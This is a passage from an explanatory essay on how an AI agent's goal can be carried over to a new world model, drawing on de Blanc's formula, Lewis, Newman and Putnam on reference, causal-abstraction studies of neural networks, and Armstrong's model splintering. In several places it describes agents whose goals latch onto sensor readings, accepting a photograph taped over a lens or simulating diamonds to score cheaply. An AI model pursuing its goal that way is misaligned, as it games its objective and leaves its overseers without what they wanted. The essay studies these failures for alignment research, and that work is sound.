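The best-fitting match can pick out the wrong thing because it is anchored to the sensor readings but not to the diamond. In the old model, the only lasting difference between "diamond" and "no diamond" is the reading each one gives. When the picture and the contents can differ, that difference in readings follows the picture, so the picture matches the old concept better by the only evidence the formula uses. A more reliable camera makes the problem worse. With an error rate of 0.1%, the diamond map's penalty for the mixed states would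 be about 13.8 instead of 9.0. Weighting the states by how often they occur would narrow the gap but couldn't reverse it, because the image map gets the readings right in every state.

The best match can be wrong even if the programmers use a four-state model of the vault and camera from the start, instead of a two-state one. Suppose the agent later switches to a renamed copy of the four-state model. One map between the copies is the correct renaming. Another is the same except that it swaps the two states in which the camera shows a diamond. Both are exact matches with a total of 0, because these two states give the same readings and respond to both actions in the same way. Under the swapped map, a vault with a diamond both inside it and on camera counts as empty. The goal is precise in the four-state model, but nothing the agent can do or see depends on the diamond, so matching structure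 can't determine which state has one.

### A better match somewhere else

Even a map that ignores appearances can pick out the wrong part of the world. Old models are usually a little wrong about reality, but a computer can be programmed to follow them exactly. If the agent's new model includes such a computer, the computer's simulation may match the old model better than reality does.

The closest published version of this argument is in a discussion of a proposal that relies on structural matching. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a forum post, describes an agent that lives in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent wants as many gliders as possible, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. To "release" this agent into a universe with unknown physics, the post encodes histories of the grid as strings of bits, including histories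 that break the rules. The new utility function can then score any universe, and it rewards having many cells that obey the rules of Life and many gliders among them. The choice of encoding has a limited effect, because switching encodings is equivalent to changing the probabilities of universes by a bounded factor.

One commenter points out that the gliders in physics may well belong to a computer running the Game of Life in software, in which case finding them would be most of the work. Requiring an exact match would also be fragile, since a single cosmic ray that flips a bit would break the rules of Life. The commenter adds that some random noise could plausibly pass for a history of Life, which is a problem for any method that allows unrestricted maps. They suggest giving the agent's predictor access to a simulator of Life and seeing where in the world the simulator helps it predict,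 but say that their tricks for encouraging the predictor to use the simulator have serious flaws.

Neither the post nor the commenter treats a software glider as a mistake, and for this agent it probably isn't one, because a glider is a pattern and a pattern on a computer is as good as any other. The post similarly predicts that a utility function of this form would value emulated brains as well as biological ones. But for a diamond maximizer, a simulated diamond is the wrong referent. A simulated carbon atom may follow exactly the rules in the programmers' textbook, and nothing in the structure shows that the programmers wanted physical atoms.

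A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect under de Blanc's formula, where a lower total means a better match. In the old model, a particle hops between two sites at every time step. The real particle misses 1% of its hops, and a computer nearby simulates one that never misses. The new model has four states, one for each combination of real and simulated positions. The only action is "wait", and the agent's instruments give the same reading in every state. A map that follows the simulated particle has a total of about 2.5. A map that follows the real particle has an infinite total, because the old model allows no missed hops. Blurring this second map slightly, so that each real position has a small chance of translating to the wrong old one, lowers its total to about 2.8, which is still worse than the total for the map that follows the simulation.

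A camera on the real particle would reverse this result. At a 1% error rate, the map that follows the simulation would lose about 9 on wrong readings, far more than the 0.3 it gains on the moves. So the simulation objection is weak for goals about things the agent can observe directly. It is stronger for goals about things far from any sensor, such as atoms inside a distant planet, where the match has to rely on structure alone.

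This is roughly the reverse of what happened to AIXI-atomic, which kept the old physics and came to believe that the real diamonds were patterns inside a computer, so its goal moved to the universe outside. Here the agent has the correct physics, and its goal moves into the computer. In practice the agent would also gain an easy way to score well, since simulating a great deal of diamond takes far less matter than making it.

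### Would more evidence settle it?

One strong objection is that these examples have too few sensors and actions. Real agents have many of both, and each one rules out some of the wrong maps. The labelled moves excluded the flipped corridor, and a single camera was enough to bring the particle back from the simulation.

In the vault, more instruments help up to a point. Suppose both models also include a scale that reports "heavy" when the diamond is there, with the same 1% error rate. The diamond map and the image map now tie at about 13.7, because each disagrees with one instrument in the two mixed states. A third map fits better, at about 13.1. It counts a state as "diamond" if there is a diamond or a picture of one, so the agent would still accept a photograph. If the models also include an X-ray machine, the diamond map fits best.

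The diamond map wins only because the new model assumes that nobody can fool the scale or the X-ray machine. If the agent learns that all three instruments can be fooled, the formula again scores a map based on appearances above the diamond map, this time one that follows the majority of the three readings. Each added instrument helps by making it harder for an agent to deceive itself, but the goal still refers to the readings.

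An instrument also helps with the match only if the old model includes it. If the agent gets its X-ray machine after the programmers set the goal, somebody has to tell it what the machine should show for a diamond. People could do this by answering questions about examples, but a system that learns to imitate their answers may run into the same problem.

Acting on the world is often more informative than watching it, but how much the agent learns depends on which actions it tries. Suppose a system's state is one number, z, and its next value is on average Az + Ba, where a is the agent's action. If the agent always chooses a = z, the data determine only the sum A + B. A model with A = 0.5 and B = 0.3 and a model with A = 0.2 and B = 0.6 both predict 0.8z, so more of the same data can't distinguish them. If the agent then tries a = 0, the first model predicts 0.5z and the second 0.2z. Zhang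 and colleagues note that if some part of the action never varies independently of the state, two models may match exactly on the recorded behaviour but differ on other actions.

They also worked out how large the disagreement can be. Let ρ be the variance of the action in its least varied direction once the state is fixed. If ρ is above 0, a model with the lowest possible prediction error recovers the dynamics up to rotation or reflection. But no trained model reaches that minimum. For any excess error δ on the training data, they constructed a model whose error on freely varied actions is δ/ρ. If the agent adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its choices, ρ is 0.01 and the error can be 100 times δ. Other models with the same training error may do much better.

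Their experiments, on simulated systems seen through four kinds of distortion, show the same trend. When the action depended entirely on the state, the models predicted accurately for the usual actions and badly for others. Varying the actions more reduced both these errors and the distance by which a planner missed its target. The theory covers only linear dynamics with bell-curve noise, so the factor of 100 may not hold for more complex systems.

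A competent agent tends to lack varied data because it avoids actions it expects to turn out badly. Klindt and colleagues found a related problem in tests on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Their method could identify the arm's state when the data covered its positions evenly, but not when a policy was steering the arm towards goals, which kept it to a small part of its possible positions. In the vault, an agent that has never seen a tampered camera has no data to tell a diamond from a picture of one, and the people in charge have good reasons not to let it experiment.

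Even unlimited experiments would not fully determine one kind of structure, namely what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives an example with two models and a random number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In both models, the first action leads to the outcome U. The second action leads to U in one model and to 1 − U in the other. Either action gives outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both models, so no number of ordinary trials can tell the models apart. But if the first action has led to 0.9, one model implies that the second would have led to 0.9, and the other implies 0.1. Predicting the full distribution of outcomes instead of the average doesn't solve this problem. A model that generates full distributions can attach a hidden noise value to each outcome, but those values can be relabelled separately for each action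 without changing any testable prediction.

Most goals don't depend on this, because computing an action's expected utility requires only the distribution of its outcomes. But some do, such as treating patients without leaving anyone worse off than they would have been untreated. If the outcome is a patient's health and U is the outcome without treatment, the treatment harms nobody in the first model and half of all patients in the second. A translation map that matched the old model's outcomes perfectly could lead the agent to either model.

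Choosing between them requires an added assumption or a different kind of data, such as two outcomes for the same event from a simulator. *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the unseen disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and a current do, so their effects nearly add over a short time. The boat's position under a different heading is then roughly its observed position plus the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings. Across four simulated systems, this method raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. It can fail when objects collide or when the disturbance scales the command, as a worn motor does. Trials that show only one outcome per event can sometimes reveal that the disturbance and the action interact strongly, but they can't confirm that their effects simply add.

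## Can a concept be found by the role it plays?

De Blanc's search has to match every state of the old model with states of the new one, even if the goal is about a single kind of thing. A programmer who cares only about diamonds could instead describe a diamond, as Hibbard suggested doing for a person, and write a program that looks for whatever fits the description in the agent's current model. The program would run again whenever the agent changed its model. The programmer wouldn't need to know in advance how the new model represents diamonds, as long as the description still identified them.

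### Searching a readable model

Arbital's article first suggests limiting the agent's world models to a format that people understand, because nobody can check a description against an arbitrary program. The format should still be general enough to explain any computable stream of observations. One example, which the article describes as unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which others at the next time step. The arrows stand for causes, so a program can look up what caused a given picture.

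A richer format might contain objects, causal relations and categories of similar things. The simplest hypothesis that predicts well might then already have a category for diamonds, say number 803,844, and the program would only need to find it. This approach could fail much as AIXI-atomic did, if the most natural way to represent the world in the chosen format is to simulate another program that simulates the world.

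Arbital gives two short descriptions that such a program might use: "things that are bound to four similar things" and "the causes of pictures of diamonds".

Each carbon atom in diamond is bound to four others at the corners of a tetrahedron, but the atoms in crystals of silicon, germanium and grey tin have the same arrangement. An agent that maximized the number of things bound to four similar things would have good reason to make silicon crystals instead of diamond, since silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight and carbon less than 1%. The description isn't limited to atoms, so it also fits the knots in a fishing net, each of which is tied to four similar knots.

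Arbital also has a longer description, of things that each consist of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, and that share things of the first kind with four similar neighbours in a tetrahedron. The three kinds are electrons, protons and neutrons. This description rules out fishing nets, as well as silicon, germanium and tin, whose atoms have 14, 32 and 50 protons.

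It also rules out some diamond. About 1.1% of natural carbon atoms have seven neutrons instead of six, and neither these atoms nor any atoms bonded to them fit the description. In ordinary diamond, an atom and its four neighbours all have six neutrons with probability 0.989⁵, or about 0.946, so the agent would ignore roughly 5% of the atoms that Yudkowsky's definition counts.

That error is small, but every detail that excludes silicon requires the programmers to know something about the model they are searching. Even a description that mentions neutrons would match nothing in a model that has no atoms and treats diamond as a single material with a certain hardness.

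### The causes of pictures

Using pictures avoids having to describe atoms, but every picture has many causes. A photograph of a diamond depends on the diamond, the lamp, the camera and the photographer. The program could rule out the lamp and the camera by comparing the photograph with photographs of graphite taken with the same equipment.

The diamond and the pattern of light reaching the lens both remain candidates, because both are present for every picture of a diamond and absent for every picture of graphite. If none of the sample pictures is faked, the two fit equally well. Like the agent guarding the vault, an agent that settled on the pattern of light would be satisfied with a photograph of a diamond taped over the lens. The programmers could tell the agent to go back a fixed number of causal steps from the picture, but the number of steps between a diamond and its picture depends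 on how finely the model divides the process.

A note in the Arbital article credits a stranger problem to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Suppose an agent can reason about distant superintelligences. One of these could predictably decide to simulate many agents like this one, so that the agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever the superintelligence chose.

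When several things fit a description, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of treating the candidates as a probabilistic mixture, as de Blanc's φ does with square 3. But the agent then has to find the programmers in its new model, perhaps by looking for the agents that caused its code, and that description can go wrong in the same ways.

A proposal in an online forum aims to make the search easier by restricting how the programs work internally. Some simple program describes how dog-shaped patches of pixels behave in a video. The proposer argues that if dogs exist as physical objects that people value, another program with a very similar internal structure describes the objects causing those patches. The dogs would be easy to find in this second program because they would occupy the same place in it as the patches do in the first.

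A commenter suggested formalizing this with the Kolmogorov structure function, a tool for comparing descriptions of data by their length and how closely they fit. The proposer replied that this tool deals with a program's output and not its internal structure. If the program were an atomic model of physics, dogs would be stable clouds of atoms, and the tool wouldn't help find those clouds.

The proposal still lacks ways to compare the complexity of different kinds of models and to identify the same object in two of them. It also seems better suited to dogs, whose bodies move much as their images do, than to diamonds, since we can learn little about a diamond's chemical bonds from its image.

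### Defining a term by its role

The descriptions so far use only one or two facts about diamonds. The philosopher David Lewis worked out how to use all of a theory's claims about a term. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he considered scientists who introduce several new words at once and explain them only by stating the theory that contains them.

He writes the theory as one long sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are the new terms. All the other words are old ones whose meaning people already understand. Replacing the new terms with variables gives a formula, T[x₁, …, xₙ], and any list of things that makes the formula true is a realization of the theory. The statement that at least one realization exists is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis then defines the new terms by

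tᵢ = the i-th thing in the only list x₁, …, xₙ for which T[x₁, …, xₙ] is true

In an example from *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, a detective tells a story about X, Y and Z, and it turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard. If the story is true only of those three people, in that order, then "X" meant Plum all along.

The method could do much of what the programmers of 1910 needed. They could have described carbon as the element that occurs as both diamond and graphite, burns to a gas that clouds limewater, and has atoms about twelve times as heavy as hydrogen atoms. Silicon does not fit this description. An agent that later learned nuclear physics would look for whatever fits it best and find nuclei with six protons, which is the rebinding that AIXI-atomic failed to make.

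Lewis gives a similar example from biology. A theory might introduce hormones as unknown substances that certain cells secrete and that control certain reactions. Biochemists later find chemicals that do this. If their theory also implies that nothing else does this, it follows from the definitions that the hormones are those chemicals. Most philosophers of science had thought that a bridge law like this one had to be assumed separately.

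Lewis holds that a term can name something that fits its description imperfectly, provided that it comes "near enough". If nothing comes close, he holds that the term names nothing, as with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. He gives no measure of nearness, just as de Blanc gives no cutoff. This matters for carbon-14, which burns like ordinary carbon but is too heavy for the 1910 description. "All nuclei with six protons" and "nuclei with six protons and six neutrons" are both good near fits, and choosing between them by a measure of nearness would ignore why anyone wanted diamonds.

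If two lists fit equally well, the 1970 paper treats the theory as false and its terms as naming nothing. Lewis thought scientists could reasonably hope to avoid this. One of his examples is a machine whose states are known only by how they respond to inputs, which is essentially the kind of model de Blanc used. Lewis expected that a complete account of the mechanism would usually have only one realization. The symmetrical corridor and the renamed copy of the vault are exceptions, but he did not claim that a good theory was guaranteed a single realization.

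In 1970, David Lewis held that a term refers to nothing if two candidates fit its role equally well. He later accepted that such a term could refer equally to both. The 1970 rule might be safer for an agent, because a goal that refers to nothing gives the programmers an obvious reason to step in.

Lewis also considered what happens to a term's meaning when scientists revise the theory. The term could take its meaning from the current version, but then it might drift far from its first meaning through a series of changes too small to notice. Or it could keep its first meaning, which works only if a term can name something that nearly fits the theory. Lewis did not choose between these options. For a goal, the second at least keeps the original description as a fixed standard.

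Finding a concept by its role depends on the old words keeping their meaning when applied to new things. "Heavier than" has to mean the same for atoms as it does for stones. Lewis warned that anyone defining theoretical terms using only the language of observation might well run into trouble with multiple realizations, where more than one set of things fits the definitions. Programmers who can interpret only an AI's sensor readings and commands are close to that position, since they have no agreed words for the hidden parts of its model.

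### Newman's objection

The philosopher Bertrand Russell's theory of the 1920s had the purest form of this problem. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018) describes it as the thesis that all our empirical knowledge in physics concerns structure alone. On this view, we might learn from physics that some relation connects the things behind our perceptions in a certain pattern, but not what that relation is.

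The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Suppose the theory claims that the world contains things related in a pattern with n positions, where S is the set of pairs of positions that the pattern connects. Take any n things in the world and assign each of them to a different position. Then define a relation R that holds between two things exactly when S connects their positions:

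R = {(x, y) : (f(x), f(y)) is in S}

where f(x) is the position of x. R has the required pattern by construction. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, then R exists, and the theory has told us only that there are at least n things.

Three objects form nine ordered pairs (including each object paired with itself), so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among them. A theory might claim that some relation holds from one object to a second, from the second to the third, and for no other pair. Six of the 512 relations fit, one for each order of the objects, and they exist whatever the objects are.

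The same trick defeats "bound to four similar things". We can number the atoms in a diamond and an equal number of grains of sand, and call two grains "linked" when the atoms with the same numbers share a bond. Every grain is then linked to four similar grains, except those matched to atoms on the diamond's surface. An agent that accepted this relation would count the sand as diamond and have no reason to make more.

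Nobody would call these grains bonded, but we need a reason to rule the relation out. Newman thought that defenders of structure would have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and that this distinction was hard to justify. Russell wrote to him about the objection in April 1928. Scholars still dispute how Russell saw the challenge, and Landini argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not".

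*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* offers a way to rank relations without judging their importance. The gerrymandered relation is built from an existing theory, so, other things being equal, we should prefer the theory that came first. This explains what is wrong with the links between the grains, which someone had to copy from a diamond. The ranking helps an agent less when it searches a model it has just learned, because the right part of the model and the wrong ones may all have appeared at the same time.

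Descriptions based on causes don't obviously escape Newman's objection. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that the objection applies to every version of the causal theory of perception, not only Russell's. If any relation with the right pattern can count as "causes", then any such relation can also count as the one between a diamond and its picture.

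### Putnam's permutations

Newman's objection still allows the words we already understand to help fix the meanings of others. In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what would happen if there were no such words, because every word got its meaning from its role in our total theory of the world.

Take a world with three objects: a gem, a piece of coal and a box. The gem is in the box and the coal isn't. Now shift what every word refers to, so that each name moves on to the next object, and change the meaning of "is in" to match:

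| Word | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the gem | the coal |
| "the coal" | the coal | the box |
| "the box" | the box | the gem |
| "is in" | holds between gem and box | holds between coal and gem |

On the shifted reading, "is in" holds between the coal and the gem but not between the box and the gem. So "The diamond is in the box" is still true, and "The coal is in the box" is still false. "Something is in the box" is also still true.

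Any rearrangement π of the objects gives a new reading of the names and relations that preserves the truth value of every sentence. If a name referred to x, it now refers to π(x), and if a relation held between x and y, it now holds between π(x) and π(y). Every simple sentence keeps its truth value, so sentences built from these with "not", "and" or "some" do too. Three objects have six rearrangements, counting the one that moves nothing, so six readings fit everything true of this world.

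Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, sums up the result by saying that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, as long as the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to say a theory could be ideal by every test we have and still be false. Lewis found this incredible and looked for the mistake in the argument.

How an agent acts under the shifted reading depends on how that reading treats situations that haven't happened yet. Suppose "is in" holds between the coal and the gem whenever the gem is physically in the box. Then "the diamond is in the box" is true in exactly the same situations as before, and an agent trying to keep it true would still guard the gem. But suppose the shifted "is in" is simply a list containing the pair coal and gem. This reading also fits everything that is true now, but the sentence would stay true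 after a thief took the gem, so the agent would do nothing to stop the theft. Changing what the words refer to is harmless if the goal is still true in exactly the same situations, but evidence about the present can't guarantee that.

Putnam argued that adding a constraint, such as that "diamond" must refer to whatever causes people to say "diamond", does not settle what the word refers to. He called such a constraint "just more theory", because it is another sentence that a shifted reading can make true by changing what "causes" refers to.

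Lewis replied that the correct reading has to obey the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. For an agent, programmers can write the constraint into the search program, which follows the arrows in the agent's model, instead of adding a statement about causes to the model. The program's instructions aren't open to reinterpretation. But this works only if the arrows stand for causes, which is why Arbital calls for a format that people can read.

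### Natural properties

Lewis's own constraint, adapted from a suggestion by the philosopher G. H. Merrill, is that some classes of things are more eligible than others for words to refer to. Most classes are arbitrary collections, such as the coffee in Lewis's cup together with a sparrow and his left shoe. The few that follow real similarities and differences in nature are more eligible.

Lewis treats eligibility as a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of "grue" things is less eligible still (roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does). The most eligible properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more eligible when we can define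 them from the fundamental ones in fewer steps. The best interpretation of our words strikes a balance between choosing eligible referents and making our theory true.

This rules out the links between grains of sand, whose definition would be an enormous list. It probably also counts against a diamond simulated in a computer, since defining one requires describing the machine and its program as well as diamond. It doesn't rule out silicon crystals, which are as natural a class as diamonds. If a description fits both, the programmers still have to improve it.

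Putnam called talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and thought it conflicted with the view that everything is physical. Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover such properties, so someone who takes physics at face value should accept them. Lewis seems to have the better argument here, but his solution commits him to a substantial view about the world. Van Fraassen (1997), in his own *Putnam's Paradox*, calls it "anti-nominalism", the view that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary.

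Lewis also conceded that some indeterminacy would remain. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked how we know that a word for rabbits doesn't refer to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in their lives. Lewis thought these were at most slightly less eligible than rabbits. The difference hardly matters in conversation, but an agent that maximized the number of rabbits would breed as many as possible, while one that maximized rabbit stages could do equally well with fewer, longer-lived rabbits.

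For an agent, the most serious difficulty is that a definition's length depends on the terms available. In the vault example, one of the wrong maps between the two copies of the four-state model counted a state as "diamond" when the vault's contents and the camera's picture disagreed. If the model has one variable for the contents and another for the picture, this definition is longer than the correct one, so a rule that prefers short definitions rejects it. But an equally accurate model could have one variable for the picture and another for whether the picture is wrong. "Disagreement" would then be a single variable, while defining the vault's contents would require both variables.

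Lewis would say that the definitions should start from the fundamental properties of physics, whatever variables the agent uses. But then the agent needs the correct fundamental physics and a way to define a vault in terms of it, which brings back the problem of the unknown substrate. Any rule that favours simplicity, including the rules for extending a reward function to a finer model, requires a similar choice of terms. Natural latents, hidden variables that several parts of the data each reveal, are an attempt to define naturalness without starting from a fixed list of properties.

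### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have run into this problem in practice. A network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often want to know whether the network solves a task by a particular method, and which activations represent each step. To find out, they can use a framework called causal abstraction, which matches the network to a simple algorithm whose steps people understand.

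The researchers choose an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of variables. One part of this list stands for a step in the algorithm. To test the match, they run the network on one input, replace that part of the list with the value it has on another input, convert the list back into activations, and let the network finish. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The match passes the test if the network and the algorithm give the same answer, and the percentage of tests passed is the interchange intervention accuracy.

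This is a stricter test than Newman's or Putnam's, because the match has to hold when researchers intervene in the network. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it is also easy to satisfy if the map can be any invertible function. They made five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite pieces of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
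- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly, at least for the usual interventions, which take replacement values from other inputs.

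The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since each layer's activations still identify the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm would have at that step. It puts this value in one variable and stores a record of the earlier steps in the variables that researchers leave alone. When researchers swap in a different value, the map converts the altered variables into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, much as the numbering of the grains of sand supplied the structure of the bonds.

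The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and finding it might require complete knowledge of the network. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how well they could train different kinds of maps. The simplest leaves the activations unchanged, the linear one rotates or reflects them, and the most flexible is a neural network that can run in reverse.

One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A small three-layer network learned this with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, an algorithm that first checks each pair separately fit the early layers well but the third much worse. With non-linear maps, it fit every layer almost perfectly. In the best of five runs, the non-linear maps also achieved over 80% on untrained networks with random settings.

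The result was stronger for language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm for this task first determines the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The maps also reached 100% on models with random settings. Those models hadn't learned anything about names, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

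A few results count against the idea that anything matches anything in practice. For the task with pairs, an algorithm that copies the first item scored only about 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small to find this match, though the activations seemed to contain the information. In the language task, accuracy was low on test sentences that shared no names with the sentences used to train the map. Someone searching for a concept could therefore require that a map also work on cases unlike those it was trained on. An agent entering a new ontology will face such cases, but the programmers may have no examples of them when they choose the map.

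### What restricting the map costs

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as most of this research already does. Some evidence supports this. As the largest Pythia model trained, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while a flexible map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout. The model only started to master the task around training step 3,000, so the linear map seems to reflect something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

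A linear map finds only what a network stores linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models represent some grammatical structure non-linearly, and that they place numbers on a helix. In the task with pairs, the linear map's poor result in the third layer could mean that the network no longer keeps the comparisons as separate steps, or that it keeps them in a form the map can't read. The non-linear map's success doesn't settle which, since that map also succeeds with untrained networks.

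Researchers faced the same trade-off earlier with probes, small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. They tried limiting how much a probe could memorize, measuring accuracy against complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions, but never agreed on a standard. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Someone with reason to think a feature is linear can use linear maps, and everyone else has to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

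If the restriction on the map is too tight, the search can return the wrong goal, which is worse for an agent than finding nothing. Suppose the agent guarding the vault has a network that stores two numbers. The first is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the picture is wrong and 0 if it is right. This is an efficient way to store the situation, because pictures are rarely wrong. There is a diamond in the vault when exactly one of the numbers is 1. A linear map, here a weighted sum of the two numbers with a cutoff, can't get all four cases right. If it handles the two cases where the picture is right, it must either count a photograph as a diamond or reject a real diamond behind a broken camera.

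If nobody has tampered with the camera in the examples used for the search, the first number alone fits them perfectly. The linear search would appear to have found the diamond, with no errors, but the agent would protect the picture. A more flexible map could combine the two numbers correctly, but it could just as easily combine them in other ways that fit the same examples, so the programmers would need some other reason to choose the right one.

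## What happens when a concept comes apart in a finer model?

Many concepts bundle properties that coincide in the situations people know, as a diamond and its picture do in an untampered vault, and a better model contains situations where those properties separate. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering in *Generalised models*, a sequence of five forum posts he began in 2020. De Blanc wanted a program that would always return the best available translation of a goal, whereas Armstrong wanted an agent to notice when the old goal has several good translations that disagree.

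### Refinement and refactoring

Armstrong describes a model by three things, M = (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, such as the pressure of a gas or the colour of an object. E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. In Newton's mechanics, the features include mass and velocity, and the environments exclude speeds close to that of light. Q is a probability distribution that connects the features, so that Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that a situation belongs to the set E₁, given that it belongs to E₂. Such a model can predict the next moment from the present one, or a gas's temperature from its pressure and volume. De Blanc's transition tables cover only models that advance step by step.

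A second model, M* = (F*, E*, Q*), is a refinement of M if it covers every environment that M covered and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. To make "covers" exact, Armstrong uses a map q from part of E*, called E₀*, onto E. Every old environment has at least one new environment that q sends to it, and it may have many. Like de Blanc's φ, the map q translates new into old, but it can leave some new environments without any translation. To compare the two models on an old question, we gather all the new environments that q sends to the old ones and calculate

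Q₀*(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that translate into E₁. M* is a refinement of M if Q₀* is at least as good as Q.

Armstrong's example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T through a constant R in the same way for every gas. The van der Waals equation adds properties that vary from gas to gas, such as the volume of the molecules themselves. The old environment "one mole of gas in 22.7 litres at 0 °C" becomes separate environments for nitrogen, carbon dioxide and so on, and q maps each of them back to the old environment by discarding the information about which gas it is.

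At that density, the van der Waals equation puts the pressure of carbon dioxide only about 0.5% below the ideal value. But if we squeeze the mole into one litre at 27 °C, the ideal law gives 25.0 bar for every gas, while the van der Waals equation gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide.

Now suppose the old model came with a reward function R. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model that satisfies

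R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E₀*

This is de Blanc's U(φ(s)) again, except that it leaves R* free to take any value outside E₀*, where the old model didn't apply. That freedom is often harmless. For example, an agent that aims to keep a tank at a certain pressure can adopt the van der Waals equation without trouble, since pressure is still one of the features.

Total rest mass, the mass of things at rest, is a harder case. In Newton's mechanics, the mass of a box of particles is the sum of the particles' masses. In special relativity, the motion of the particles adds to the rest mass of the whole. Two particles of mass m that fly apart in opposite directions, each at 60% of the speed of light, have a combined rest mass of 2.5m, not 2m. At everyday speeds the difference is too small to notice, so both quantities are good successors to the Newtonian one. An agent that maximizes the sum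 of the particles' rest masses has to collect more matter, but an agent that maximizes the rest mass of the whole could also gain by heating the matter it already has.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example is a toy case borrowed from Yudkowsky. A factory contains only two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark when the lights go out, and bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow. Someone who thinks only about colour trains a machine to count rubes, so the reward is the number of red objects. The machine also detects texture, shape and glow.

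In the machine's richer model, counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects gives the same total as counting red ones. So does any weighted mixture α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark whose weights add up to 1, because a rube has all four properties and a blegg has none. The weights can even be negative. The last column of the table below uses cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red, which penalizes the very property that the trainer was counting:

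| Object | Red | Smooth | Cube | Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube (red, smooth, dark cube) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg (blue, furred, glowing egg) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four yes-or-no features allow 16 kinds of object, and the training examples fix the reward for only two of them. If the machine later gets a paint sprayer, what it does will depend on which refactoring was chosen. If it counts red objects, it has a reason to paint bleggs red, and if it counts cubes, it has no reason to paint anything. If it uses the mixture in the last column, it has a reason to paint rubes blue, because painting raises each rube from 1 to 2.

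The negative weight does no harm as long as the properties occur together. Armstrong imagines that the machine sometimes sees only an object's colour. When it sees a red object, its Q still contains the correlations from training, so it infers that the object is also a smooth, dark cube and gives it the correct score of 1, rather than the −1 that redness alone would give. The refactorings give different results only when the machine meets, or expects to meet, objects that break the correlation.

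Adding features doesn't necessarily splinter a concept. Suppose the machine learns to distinguish shades and finds that some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs are bluish-purple. Counting the red and reddish-purple objects still gives the same total as counting the smooth objects or the cubes, so the concept of a rube survives with a little more detail.

The reward can splinter, however, if the machine learns what the objects are made of. In Armstrong's version, all the training rubes contained palladium and all the training bleggs contained vanadium, but many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. The reward splinters even though neither the trainer nor the machine knew about the metals during training. To notice the splintering, the machine has to be able to work out afterwards what the training objects contained.

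Two machines can also share a concept without sharing any features. If one tracks colour and texture and the other shape and glow, they will sort every training object the same way. If both later adopt the full set of features, Armstrong expects them to agree on whether "rube" still has a single natural extension. The training objects serve as anchors between the two models.

Armstrong applies the same idea to sensors. A machine could have one feature for an object's colour and another for the colour that its detector reports. The two always agree in training, so the machine might learn to value the report. When its model grows to include faulty detectors, it can detect that its reward has two good but conflicting refactorings.

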